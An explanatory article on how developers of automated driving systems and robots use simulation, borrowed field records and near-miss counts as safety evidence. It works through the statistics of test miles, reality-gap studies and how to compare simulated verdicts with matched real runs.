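# Simulators, transferred field data and near-misses as safety evidence for AI-based vehicles and robots

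## Why safety evidence is borrowed and how it can mislead

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. It relies heavily on machine-learning models, especially to recognise what its cameras and other sensors pick up. Similar models now steer delivery robots, warehouse trucks and robot arms that work close to people. Before a company puts one of these machines among the public, it has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The United Nations' draft rules for ADS rest on the safety case and set no single pass mark for performance, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A UN vehicle standards forum has since adopted global rules, UN News reported in June in *New global rules clear the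 road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The obvious evidence for a safety case is a long record of safe operation. But because deaths and serious injuries are rare, that record takes so long to build that developers borrow evidence from elsewhere. They run the system in simulation, reuse records from a similar place or an earlier version, and count near-misses instead of crashes. "Substitute evidence" means any evidence used this way in place of failures observed in the intended operation.

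### How many miles without a death

Suppose that a car has the same small probability F of causing a death in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F. Its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times, which for a tiny F is almost exactly e^(−Fn). Now choose a confidence level C, say 95%. The test has done its work once a car with failure rate F would have had only a 1 − C chance, here 5%, of coming through without a death. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

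miles = −ln(1 − confidence) / failure rate

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applies this formula to human driving. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 0.0000000109. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and 3.0 divided by F is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The benchmark is still about right. *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, published by the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025.

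*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a failure-free record of this length would occur at most 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above the bound, not that the car is safe with 95% probability. So a car exactly as safe as the average human driver would fail the 275-million-mile test 19 times out of 20. A car ten times safer would still fail it about one time in four. A single death raises the distance needed for the same claim to roughly 435 million miles.

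Other questions take more miles to answer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and that showing a car is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion. Developers aim for much more than a 20% improvement. Zhao and colleagues take one death in 10 billion miles as a likely target, for which the formula gives 30 billion miles.

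Road testing is still useful. The same formula gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, which a modest fleet can drive in a month or two. Waymo's driverless taxis have by now covered a distance on the order of 275 million miles. But Waymo is only one company, and it reached that distance after years of carrying passengers, while a safety case has to be made before a service starts carrying them.

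### Why the miles have to be earned again

The formula assumes that the failure rate F is constant. But a retrained model that recognises pedestrians better may unexpectedly recognise trailers worse. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a significant new software version, or a move to another country, as a change in the failure rate, with one unknown rate before and another after.

Suppose the 100-car fleet receives a major update every two months. Each version then drives about 3.65 million miles. If nobody dies, the developer can use the same formula to claim, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 82 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 75 times the human rate. Miles driven by earlier versions are still useful evidence, because most of the car is unchanged and the developer usually has some reason to think the update is an improvement, but they cannot be given full weight. In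 *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an expert group appointed by the European Commission argued that each new model or update must meet the requirement not to increase harm, and that a good average across a company's vehicles is not enough.

Testers could send cars to cut in front of the automated car in city traffic all day, and collect in a week the close calls that would otherwise take years. But the people in the surrounding cars have not agreed to that, and some of the close calls would be collisions. The same expert group holds that experiments with new technology should not endanger road users' lives. Even ordinary road testing is in tension with that principle, because it exposes road users to the failures that testers are looking for, as *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out. Testing on a closed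 track with dummies removes the danger but covers only the situations that somebody thought to build. Provoked close calls also have a statistical weakness, because they show how the car copes with a cut-in but not how often it will meet one.

### What developers use instead

Simulators can test manoeuvres such as a cut-in, in which a slower car moves from the left lane into the automated car's lane, a little too close. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) used two simulators to test Autoware Mini, a driving system that also runs on a research car at the University of Tartu, on this manoeuvre. The detailed simulator, CARLA, generates laser-scanner readings that the software has to interpret, and models the physics of the car's body. The simple one gives the software the true position of every obstacle and moves the car by a basic steering formula. A search program varied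 the speeds, the distance at which the cut-in began and its duration. It counted a failure when the time-to-collision, the seconds left before impact if both cars continue as they are, fell below half a second.

In 2.5 hours, the simple simulator completed about 610 runs and found no failures that CARLA confirmed. In the same time, CARLA completed about 320 runs and found about 129 failures. These figures are averages over six repetitions. CARLA is also a simulator, so neither count establishes how the real car would behave, but a developer with only the simple simulator would have had no failures to report.

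Records from another setting are another kind of borrowed evidence. A company that has driven two million miles in one city between November and March might want to open its service there in June. Its records would cover wet roads and dark afternoons well, but would include much less about groups of cyclists, low evening sun, or children playing outside after supper. The European expert group raised the same problem with weather, saying that if developers mostly test automated vehicles in good conditions, nobody should compare the results with those of human drivers in bad conditions.

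Near-misses are attractive as evidence because they are so common. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking by ordinary drivers, recorded by cars connected to Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking showed up on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. Segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after controlling for road type, ramps and lanes. The link was much weaker in California, though, where the coefficient relating hard braking to crashes was 0.02, than in Virginia, where it was 0.23. So hard braking can help an engineer find dangerous stretches of road, but a formula that predicts crashes from braking in one state would go wrong in the other. The data also came from human drivers, who may brake for different reasons than software does.

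The maker of a robot that moves pallets through a warehouse where people are picking goods off the shelves faces the same choices. It can simulate a worker stepping out from behind a rack, reuse a year's log from another warehouse, which may have had wider aisles, or count emergency stops in place of injuries. Researchers also test driving software on small robot cars, which have real sensors and motors but are smaller and cheaper than full-size vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, caution that success on these small cars does not by itself carry over to a full-size vehicle.

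### What the evidence has to be about

A safety claim means little without a stated setting and task. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as snow-free city streets at speeds below 40 miles per hour. A scenario is a stretch of driving or robot work described by its setting, its actors and how they move over time, such as a van turning left at a wet junction as a cyclist comes up behind it. The ODD determines which scenarios the system is meant to handle, while the operational profile records how often each kind occurs in real use.

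The probability of failure per scenario is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write it as a weighted sum, multiplying each kind of scenario's share of real use by the chance of failure within it and adding up the results. The following example uses an invented robotaxi with only three kinds of scenario.

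| Kind of scenario | Share of real use | Chance of failure | Failures per 10 million scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following traffic | 95% | 1 in 10 million | 0.95 |
| Pedestrian crossing ahead | 4.9% | 1 in 1 million | 0.49 |
| Close cut-in | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | about 1 in 4 million | 2.44 |

Cut-ins make up one scenario in a thousand but cause about 40% of the failures. If the taxi moves to a city where drivers cut in twice as often, and the extra cut-ins replace quiet following, the failure rate rises to 3.44 per 10 million scenarios with the same software.

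The sum also shows that a substitute has to get right both how often dangerous situations arise and what happens in them. A simulator may be accurate about what happens once a car cuts in and still be wrong about how often cars do so. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) acknowledges this problem for simulated traffic modelled on recorded human driving, where dangerous events are so rare in the recordings that their simulated frequency may not match the real one. It proposes generating such events from models of human error, on the assumption that crashes rise in strict proportion to the errors behind them. A safety case that relies on this convenient assumption has to defend it.

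### False confidence and false alarms

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead, and the distinction applies equally well to the other substitutes. False confidence arises when the substitute is less demanding than reality and misses failures that the real system has. A false alarm is a reported failure that does not occur in reality.

Near-miss counts can include false alarms and omit real dangers. An automated car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag produces a false alarm. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, it does not brake, so a count of hard-braking events leaves out that encounter. Counting the warehouse robot's emergency stops has the same weakness if the sensor that triggers them also overlooks a crouching worker.

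False confidence is more dangerous than a false alarm because nothing prompts anyone to look for it. When a simulator reports a crash, engineers rerun the scenario in a better simulator or on a track, so a false alarm wastes only a little time, but they have little reason to rerun a pass. Sorokin and colleagues did so while testing their own method, which uses a simple simulator only for scenarios where it predicts that a detailed one would agree. They reran a sample of the simple simulator's passes in the detailed one, and 20% failed in an emergency-braking test with a pedestrian, as did 16% in a motorway test with different driving software. In a safety case, each of those passes would have counted as evidence in the system's favour.

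Running more simulations does not correct a simulator's bias. In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near-misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25%). The simulated rate is about a third lower, though with so few road runs the difference could be due to chance. If the simulator does underestimate the rate, more simulated runs would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. Zhao and colleagues call missed hazards catastrophic and false alarms possibly tolerable.

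False alarms can delay a system that would have saved lives. They can also lead an engineer to fix a fault that exists only in the simulator, which may make the car brake for no reason when a lorry is behind it. Still, false alarms mostly waste effort and time, and the problems they cause tend to come to light.

The two errors can also offset each other. Suppose a simulator of the invented robotaxi misses every cut-in failure and reports three times as many pedestrian failures as actually occur. Its total is 2.42 failures per 10 million scenarios, against a true 2.44, so it would look nearly perfect to a developer who checked only the total. The developer would then spend months on the pedestrian software and leave the cut-ins alone. In the city where drivers cut in twice as often, the simulator would still predict 2.42, but the true rate would be 3.44.

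## Stating the safety claim and what the substitute must reproduce

A simulator can model a car's braking accurately but misrepresent how a dark street looks to the car's sensors. It is then good evidence about stopping distances but poor evidence about whether the car will detect a pedestrian, so its value depends on what the developer wants to conclude. Practitioners in the multi-company study *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) likewise thought that a simulation good enough for testing how a car plans and steers may be unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. The first step is therefore to write down the safety claim and list what the substitute must reproduce for the claim to hold.

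### Writing the claim

A usable claim specifies the failure, the ODD, the software version, the failure rate and the confidence level. For the invented robotaxi it might read: "At night, on dry city streets with street lights and at speeds up to 60 km/h, version 12 of the software will hit an adult who walks out from the kerb in fewer than 1 in 100,000 such encounters, with 95% confidence." Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, has a similar test in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). An adult dummy walks out from the near side at 5 km/h while the car approaches on low beams at 10 to 60 km/h.

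The claim needs to define "hit", because Euro NCAP grades these crossing tests by impact speed but counts any contact in its turning tests as a failure. An impact at 8 km/h earns three quarters of the marks for a 60 km/h crossing run and none for a turning run. A simulator that is slightly wrong about impact speed might therefore be good enough for the crossing test but useless for the turning test.

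The rate determines how much evidence the developer needs. Applying the formula for failure-free miles to encounters, the developer needs about 300,000 encounters without a collision. A track crew doing 100 runs a night would take more than eight years, so the developer turns to simulation. Because the rate is per encounter, the developer does not need to know how often adults walk out at night. A rate per mile would also depend on that frequency, so the simulator or the field records would have to reproduce it.

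Without these details, the claim becomes "the robotaxi brakes safely for pedestrians at night", which a few runs at 20 km/h under bright street lights would seem to support.

### The six parts of a driving test

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six parts. The scenario, in their narrower sense, is the road and its conditions, such as light and rain. The actors are the other road users and their behavior. Perception covers the sensors and the signals they pass to the software, and localization is the car's estimate of its own position and motion. Actuation covers the steering, brakes and throttle and how the car moves in response. The last part is the control computer, including the driving software that runs on it. Planning is not a separate part because the driving decisions are what is being tested.

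Each part can be real, simulated, recorded or left out, and one test can mix these. Simulators supplied 41% of the parts in the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed. Another 28% were missing, 12.5% were real, and the rest were mixtures or models, mostly built from recordings. The missing parts were mostly on the vehicle side, with 105 studies omitting localization, 99 actuation and 92 the control computer. A study without actuation cannot test whether the robotaxi stops in time, however good its images are.

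The usual names for test setups indicate roughly which parts are real. In software-in-the-loop testing, the actual driving software runs against a simulated environment. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical equipment, often the car's own control computer, and feeds it simulated signals. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives through a partly or wholly virtual scene.

These names don't fully specify which parts of a system are real and which are simulated. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two systems that each put a real car among virtual road users. Sim-on-Wheels keeps the car's real sensors, while AD-VILS has real actuation, localization and control computer but simulated perception. Either could show how hard the robotaxi brakes, but AD-VILS could not show how well the robotaxi's camera works in the dark.

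It also matters whether the software's actions affect its next input. In open-loop replay, a developer plays a recording to the software and notes its output. If the software commands braking, the next image still shows the street from a car that did not brake. In closed-loop testing, braking changes the car's motion and therefore the next image. Replaying night recordings is a cheap way to measure the distance at which the software recognises a pedestrian, with real camera noise included, but it cannot show whether the car would have stopped. An input can also cause a failure in one kind of test but not the other.

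### Working through the night-time claim

Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h when its software recognises the adult 20 metres ahead. The brakes take hold 0.3 seconds later and slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car covers about 4 metres before it starts to slow and about 12 metres while braking (its speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). Changing one number at a time gives:

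| Change | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 m | Stops 3.8 m short |
| Camera noise delays braking by another 0.3 s | 20.4 m | Hits the pedestrian at 9 km/h |
| Brakes slow the car by 6 instead of 8 m/s² | 20.2 m | Hits the pedestrian at 6 km/h |

A simulator that leaves out either effect would report a pass where the real car has a collision. *Pedestrian Emergency Braking in Ten Weeks* (2022) describes a small test in which the simulated car stopped about a metre earlier than the real one, and both effects were possible causes. The real car's measurement of the distance to the pedestrian was noisy, and its brakes jerked on and off. The mismatch in deceleration also suggested that the brake model might need more detail. A one-metre error is a quarter of the robotaxi's margin.

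The brick pattern on the houses behind the pedestrian is not part of either distance, so it matters only if it changes when the system recognises the pedestrian, as a pale wall behind a pale coat might. The developer can check this by rendering the same run with different house fronts and seeing whether the recognition distance changes. The night-time claim does depend on lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour, which two practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* named among the effects that are costly or difficult to reproduce.

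A simulated camera image is faithful if the software responds to it as it would to the real scene, whether or not it looks real to a person. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) examined which details drove the software's output in 2,126 real street images and in simulated copies of the same scenes. They found differences that a comparison of outputs alone missed. In their illustration, a car steers left in both versions, but because of a pedestrian in the real image and a road sign in the simulated one. The matching output would be worthless as evidence about pedestrians. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) loosens the standard in another respect, by allowing differences in output that do not affect safety. If the software places the simulated pedestrian 10 centimetres too far left but brakes at the same moment,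 the image is good enough for this claim.

A claim about merging onto a motorway would reverse some of these priorities.

| Part | Braking for a pedestrian at night | Merging onto a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Street lighting is crucial, building textures hardly matter | Slip-road length and lane markings are crucial |
| Actors | A dummy walking at a steady pace is nearly enough | Drivers must speed up, slow down or make room as real ones do |
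| Perception | Camera noise in the dark is crucial | Range and speed measurements to the side and rear are crucial |
| Localization | A rough position will do | The car must know its lane and the distance to the slip road's end |
| Actuation | Brake delay and braking force are crucial | Acceleration matters more than full braking |
| Control computer | A delay of 0.3 s can cause a collision | The same delay usually matters less, unless the gap is tight |

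Carmakers already use simulations that leave out one part of the system. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) lets them assume "perfect perception", where a simulated pedestrian registers with certainty as soon as the real sensors would have classified it. They may also simplify the model of the car's motion if it keeps the characteristics that matter in the test. Euro NCAP checks perception separately. Its laboratories run five randomly chosen night-time crossings with the real car, and it asks for data from real driving in sun glare, headlamp glare and bad weather, but it accepts simulation for small changes in the pedestrian's speed or direction.

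This division of labour is sensible, but the simulation must still model braking accurately. In crossing tests, Euro NCAP provisionally allows the simulated and real cars to start emergency braking up to 0.25 seconds apart. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 metres in that time, which is nearly all of the robotaxi's margin.

Developers can check field records against the same list. In a year of night driving from another city, all six parts are real, but the street lamps may be brighter there, and the control computer may have been running version 11 of its software.

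### Why a smaller gap does not settle the verdict

Most research on the reality gap tries to reduce it. Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018 from 4,195 publications found in a database search. Of the 235, 76% aimed to reduce the gap and 94% reported some form of check.

The 94% offers limited reassurance. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the main measurements into four families, covering what the sensors register, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether safety events such as collisions occur. Only 61 studies used more than one family, and three used all four. Sensor comparisons were the most common, in 107 studies, while 34 measured safety events. In 89 studies, researchers tested only a simulator or a test rig, with no driving function. These counts describe what researchers published and don't measure how well their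 methods work.

The central objection is that a smaller discrepancy between simulation and reality does not establish that their test verdicts agree, where a verdict is a pass or fail under a rule fixed beforehand. A discrepancy matters only if it changes the car's behaviour and the new behaviour changes the verdict, and researchers have to show both by experiment. A more realistic image may leave the behaviour unchanged, whereas a small timing error can change the verdict when the car is barely able to stop.

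For example, suppose the real robotaxi brakes at only 6 m/s² and hits the pedestrian, while the simulator assumes 8 m/s² and reports a pass. The developer improves the brake model to 6.5 m/s², which removes three quarters of the error. The simulated car now needs 19 metres to stop and still passes. If the software had recognised the pedestrian 40 metres away, the original error would not have mattered, because the car would have stopped in time at either braking rate.

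Making a simulator more realistic can even turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Suppose the real car brakes at 8 m/s² but recognises the pedestrian only 16 metres away, and so just fails to stop in time. A simulator with recognition at 20 metres and braking at 6 m/s² also produces a collision, because its two errors offset each other. Correcting only the braking makes the simulated car stop 3.8 metres short of the pedestrian, so the simulator now wrongly shows no collision.

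Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers first state the decision the simulation is meant to support, the conditions, the reference for comparison and the criteria for a match. Where possible, researchers should then run the same scenarios in simulation and on the real system and report how often the verdicts differ. Lambertenghi and colleagues also note that UN guidelines call for developers to justify any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions they compared.

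### How much detail to build in

One view is that a simulator should be as detailed as possible. Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) took this view in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*. They included as many physical effects as they could because they considered it impossible to anticipate how each one would affect a closed-loop test.

They then measured how leaving out physical effects changes a simulator's predictions. They used as a reference a lap that the Technical University of Munich's driverless race car drove at Monza in 2023, at up to 267 km/h. In more than 550 simulated runs, they swapped in simpler vehicle models and recorded how far the car strayed from its planned line. The detailed model's largest deviation was within about 0.1 metres of the real car's. A model that treats the car as having one wheel at each end,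 and models with altered tyres, were off by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, or more than 40%. All but one of the models tended to predict smaller deviations than the real car's, which can create false confidence. The simple simulator in the cut-in tests by Sorokin and colleagues uses the same kind of one-wheel-per-end model.

The same experiment also supports the opposite policy of adding detail only where the claim depends on it. In hard cornering, lowering the tyres' grip by 10% had more than 18 times the effect of any simplification, so getting the grip right matters more than modelling the suspension in detail. Sagmeister and colleagues conclude that developers can omit the detailed suspension geometry but should model the delay in the steering and other actuators, whose effect does not shrink in gentle driving. The night-time claim probably also needs accurate road grip and brake delay, but only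 a simple suspension model. The results come from a stiff race car, though, and the researchers expect some differences in other vehicles.

A more detailed simulator also needs more data to set its parameters. The Munich team had no data for its tyres, so it had to fit the tyre model to the recorded lap. A simulator with hundreds of such settings may look realistic even though it relies on guesses.

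The computing time saved may not justify using a simpler simulator. Sorokin and colleagues found that their simple simulator ran only 1.8 times faster than the detailed one for emergency braking, although the factor was four in a motorway test with different software and simulators. Either speedup would help a developer who needs 300,000 encounters, but a factor of 1.8 is a small gain for leaving out the camera and the brakes.

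The selective policy is better, provided the developer tests each omission. Sagmeister and colleagues could drop the suspension geometry only because they had a detailed model to compare with. For the robotaxi, this means running a sample of encounters, including many in which the car barely stops in time, with and without the part in question, and keeping the part if any verdict changes. Retraining can make the software sensitive to something it used to ignore, so the developer has to repeat the comparison for version 13.

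## Comparing simulated runs with matched real runs

A matched run is the same scenario carried out in simulation and on the real car or robot. It is the most direct check on a simulator, because it shows whether the real system passes when the simulated one does. But real runs are slow. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a self-driving Lincoln on a closed track in California, where eight people spent half a day setting up one scenario and another half-day completing about 25 runs. Developers therefore have to choose the runs carefully and know how much they can prove.

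### Choosing the runs and fixing the rules

The scenarios should cover the whole range named in the safety claim, including situations in which the car barely copes, because almost any simulator looks good on easy runs. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small robot car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They tested a single neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, and a modular system that found obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path around them and then followed it. When the obstacles stood on straight stretches in plain view, both systems passed every run, real and simulated. The simulated and real verdicts differed only when one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it.

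Simulation can help to find such difficult cases. Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 variations of a right turn in which a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates partway, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they paused. About 2% of the variations broke the safety rule. For the track tests, they picked two failures, three passes close to failures, and two passes surrounded by other passes. This mixture is sensible, but the developer must record it, because difficult cases are far more common in the sample than in ordinary driving.

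The developer also has to fix the pass/fail rule before the first run and use the same rule in simulation and on the track. Fremont and colleagues required at least 2.5 metres between the centre of the car and the pedestrian. The car's centre is 2.1 metres from its front bumper but only 0.95 metres from its side. A pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre could therefore be 30 centimetres from the bumper or almost a metre and a half from the door, and both cases fail under the rule. That is acceptable if the developer knows it in advance. A developer who notices it only after seeing the results will be tempted to excuse some of the failed runs.

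Developers also need to decide beforehand how closely the measurements must agree. Euro NCAP has carmakers check their simulation against their own physical tests and then submit predictions. It chooses the cases for its own spot checks only after receiving the predictions, so a carmaker cannot tune the simulation to them. For a car braking towards another car, the provisional tolerances are 0.2 seconds for the start of emergency braking, one metre for the remaining distance and 1 m/s for the impact speed. Euro NCAP also compares the shape of the two deceleration curves. It lines them up at the start of braking, so this comparison does not detect a late start, but the timing tolerance can.

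At least 75% of the spot checks in each group of scenarios must meet the criteria. This may be good enough for a consumer rating, but a safety case needs an explanation for every check that fails. A simulated run can also be within tolerance of the real run and still have a different outcome. For example, if the simulated vehicle stops in time and the real one makes contact at 3 km/h, their speeds differ by less than 1 m/s, but only the real run is a collision.

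### From parts to paths to verdicts

The developer then runs each scenario in both settings and compares the results, starting with each part of the test separately. To check the sensors, the developer compares camera images or distance readings taken from the same position. To check the car's motion, the developer sends identical commands to both cars. In the indoor experiment, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one when both received the same throttle commands. Its turning circle was also 45% too tight to the left and 14% too tight to the right. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulator had been tuned on right turns.

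Traffic needs the same check, even when it consists of one dummy. The track equipment that Fremont and colleagues used could not start the dummy when the car reached a set distance, so an operator started it by hand at the end of a countdown, which introduced small timing errors. For several runs, the researchers therefore extracted the actual timings from the track and simulated the scenario again with those values. Without this step, a developer might blame the simulator for a difference caused by the operator's timing.

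Fremont and colleagues also compared trajectories, meaning where the car was at each moment, using two measures. The first is the largest deviation, in metres or seconds, so a car that is one metre off at a single point scores 1, as does a car that is one second late throughout. The second is the average deviation over the whole path. In the four tests with good position data, the largest deviation was between 5 and 11 and the average was around 1, so the simulated and real cars drove broadly the same route but were at some point several metres or several seconds apart. They concluded that their simulation was not accurate enough to yield guarantees about the real car.

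A simulated run can match a real one in its individual parts, such as steering commands, and still follow a different trajectory. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a real car at one-sixteenth scale with its simulated copy, using three neural networks trained to keep to a lane. The steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the two, but the cars' paths differed noticeably. Each command changes the next camera image, so small differences can build up during a run.

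Conversely, a large error in one part of the simulator may not affect the verdict. On the difficult indoor track, the modular system failed four of eight real runs and none of eight simulated ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues then bypassed the obstacle detection and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real and simulated cars now both passed all eight runs, and the distance between their paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The simulator had missed the failures because its depth readings were too clean, and its errors in steering and acceleration had not mattered much. Correcting the turning circle, the most conspicuous error, would therefore have been the wrong place to start. This kind of substitution requires a modular system, because a single network that maps images to commands has no point at which to insert the true positions.

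### The verdict table

The last comparison is between the pass/fail verdicts of simulated and real runs. The two-by-two table below combines all the indoor runs of both driving systems on three courses, the third in a different room. For each system on each course, the simulated runs either all passed or all failed, so how the simulated and real runs are paired doesn't affect the table.

| | Real pass | Real failure |
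|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | 17 | 7 |
| Simulated failure | 5 | 0 |

The real car failed 7 of 29 runs (24%) and the simulated car failed 5 (17%). The simulator missed all seven real failures, and all five failures it produced were false alarms. A developer who looked only at the totals might instead conclude that the simulator was slightly optimistic.

The most dangerous cell is the top-right one, a simulated pass with a real failure, and an overall agreement rate can hide it almost completely. Suppose the invented robotaxi fails 10 of 1,000 real runs but passes all 1,000 matched simulated runs. The verdicts agree in 99% of the runs, although the simulator has found none of the failures. Because most driving is uneventful, a simulator that could only produce passes would have a high agreement rate.

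Two other rates are more informative: the share of simulated passes that fail in reality, which indicates how far to trust a pass, and the share of real failures that the simulator misses. In the track experiment, 14 of the 15 runs that the simulation had marked as safe were safe, and 5 of the 8 that it had marked as unsafe were unsafe. Overall agreement was 83%, but 1 of the 15 simulated passes failed on the track, and the simulator missed 1 of the 6 real failures. In their review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for researchers to publish the whole table and to separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass/fail boundary.

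Applying the 1-in-15 failure rate to all of the roughly 1,270 passes among the original simulated variations probably gives much too high an estimate of hidden failures. It gives about 85, several times as many failures as the simulation had correctly found. The single miss came from one of the cases picked for lying close to failures, and none of the five runs of the safest-looking cases failed. For a better estimate, a developer has to work out the rate for each kind of scenario and weight it by that kind's share of real driving.

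The missed case also shows that a simulator may give little warning. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, farther than in one of the two safest-looking cases, but in one track run it came within 1.94 metres.

A single table can also mix hazards that the simulator understates with hazards that it overstates. Stocco and colleagues compared failures in 642 simulations with failures in physical tests, using either corrupted images or images altered on purpose to fool the network. Corrupted images caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the real car. Deliberate attacks worked better in simulation, where the images were easier to manipulate. Developers should therefore keep a separate table for each hazard.

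Lambertenghi and colleagues also let the real car drive while they inserted virtual obstacles into its real camera images and depth readings. The number of failures then matched the fully real runs in all six combinations of system and course, including the four failures in eight runs that ordinary simulation had missed. When the real car drove on entirely simulated sensor data, the match was poor. These results favour keeping the real sensors, but the samples are small. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 16% and 84%, so matching counts are only weak evidence that the failure rates are equal.

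### Runs that do not repeat

The same test can have different outcomes. Fremont and colleagues ran one test case five times on the track, and the car's closest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. They also ran each of four simulations five times with identical settings, and the car's path varied between runs. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from either the driving software or the timing of its connection to the simulator. The largest deviation between repeated simulations averaged between 1.1 and 3.7, compared with 5 to 11 between simulation and track, so randomness explained some of the gap but not most of it.

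A developer who ignores this randomness may reject a good simulator. Suppose the real car fails a certain scenario half the time, and a perfect simulator also produces a failure half the time. One real run and one simulated run will then give different results half the time. The developer can avoid this mistake by repeating each scenario in both settings and comparing how often each car fails.

Repeating runs also protects against lucky passes. If the simulated car hits the pedestrian in one run out of five, a single run will pass 80% of the time, but ten runs will all pass only 11% of the time. When the result changes from run to run, the scenario is probably close to the boundary between passing and failing, and it should be on the list for track testing. Repetition does not remove a constant error, such as simulated brakes that are always too strong.

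Running the same test in two simulators can reveal some constant errors. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier comparison of a pedestrian-detection system's test results in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The simulators gave inconsistent results about which scenarios led to safety violations, an inconsistency that testing in only one would not have revealed.

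Biagiola and colleagues then tried to use such differences. They generated hundreds of roads for three lane-keeping networks, ran each road in two open-source simulators, and reported a failure only if both simulators agreed. The pair predicted failures in a third simulator, modelled on a small physical car, better than either simulator did alone. Because the third simulator stood in for the real car, the experiment did not test agreement with reality.

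Counting a failure only when two simulators both show it is the wrong rule for a safety case. If each simulator independently misses 20% of real failures, this rule misses 36% of them, while counting a failure when either simulator shows it misses only 4%. The second rule produces more false alarms, but engineers can investigate those. The 4% figure is optimistic, because simulators tend to share weaknesses. If both produce camera images without noise, for example, both will miss the failures that noise causes.

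In 2026, Sorokin and colleagues tested a more recent approach, predicting where two simulators will agree. They ran a sample of scenarios through a simple and a detailed simulator and trained a classifier on the results to estimate the probability that the verdicts would match. The search for failures used the simple simulator only when the estimate exceeded a threshold. In the same amount of time, this found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. Sorokin and colleagues set the threshold with the Youden index, a standard criterion giving equal weight to both kinds of classification error. That makes sense for finding many failures quickly, but a developer who wants to cite the passes in a safety case should use a higher threshold, which sends more scenarios to the detailed simulator and lowers the risk of missing a failure.

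### What 60 matched runs can prove

Suppose that the robotaxi's developer completes 60 matched runs and the verdicts agree every time. The reasoning is the same as for miles without a death. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of 60 agreements in a row is (1 − p)^60, and setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If simulation and reality agree in all 60 runs, the developer can claim, at 95% confidence, only that they disagree in fewer than 4.9% of cases. One disagreement would raise that limit to 7.7%. Both figures assume that the runs are independent and that the developer drew them at random from the scenarios in the claim, so 60 runs of the same six scenarios would be weaker evidence.

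For the night-time claim of fewer than one collision in 100,000 encounters, a limit of 4.9% is nearly useless. Say the developer also simulates 300,000 encounters without a collision, which bounds the simulated collision rate at 1 in 100,000. A real collision can occur in an encounter that also ends in a collision in simulation, or in one that the simulator passes. The real rate can therefore be no higher than the sum of the two limits:

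real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of simulated passes with real failures

This gives 0.001% + 4.9%, or about 4.9%. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Another ten million simulated encounters would hardly change the sum, because almost all of it comes from the matched runs.

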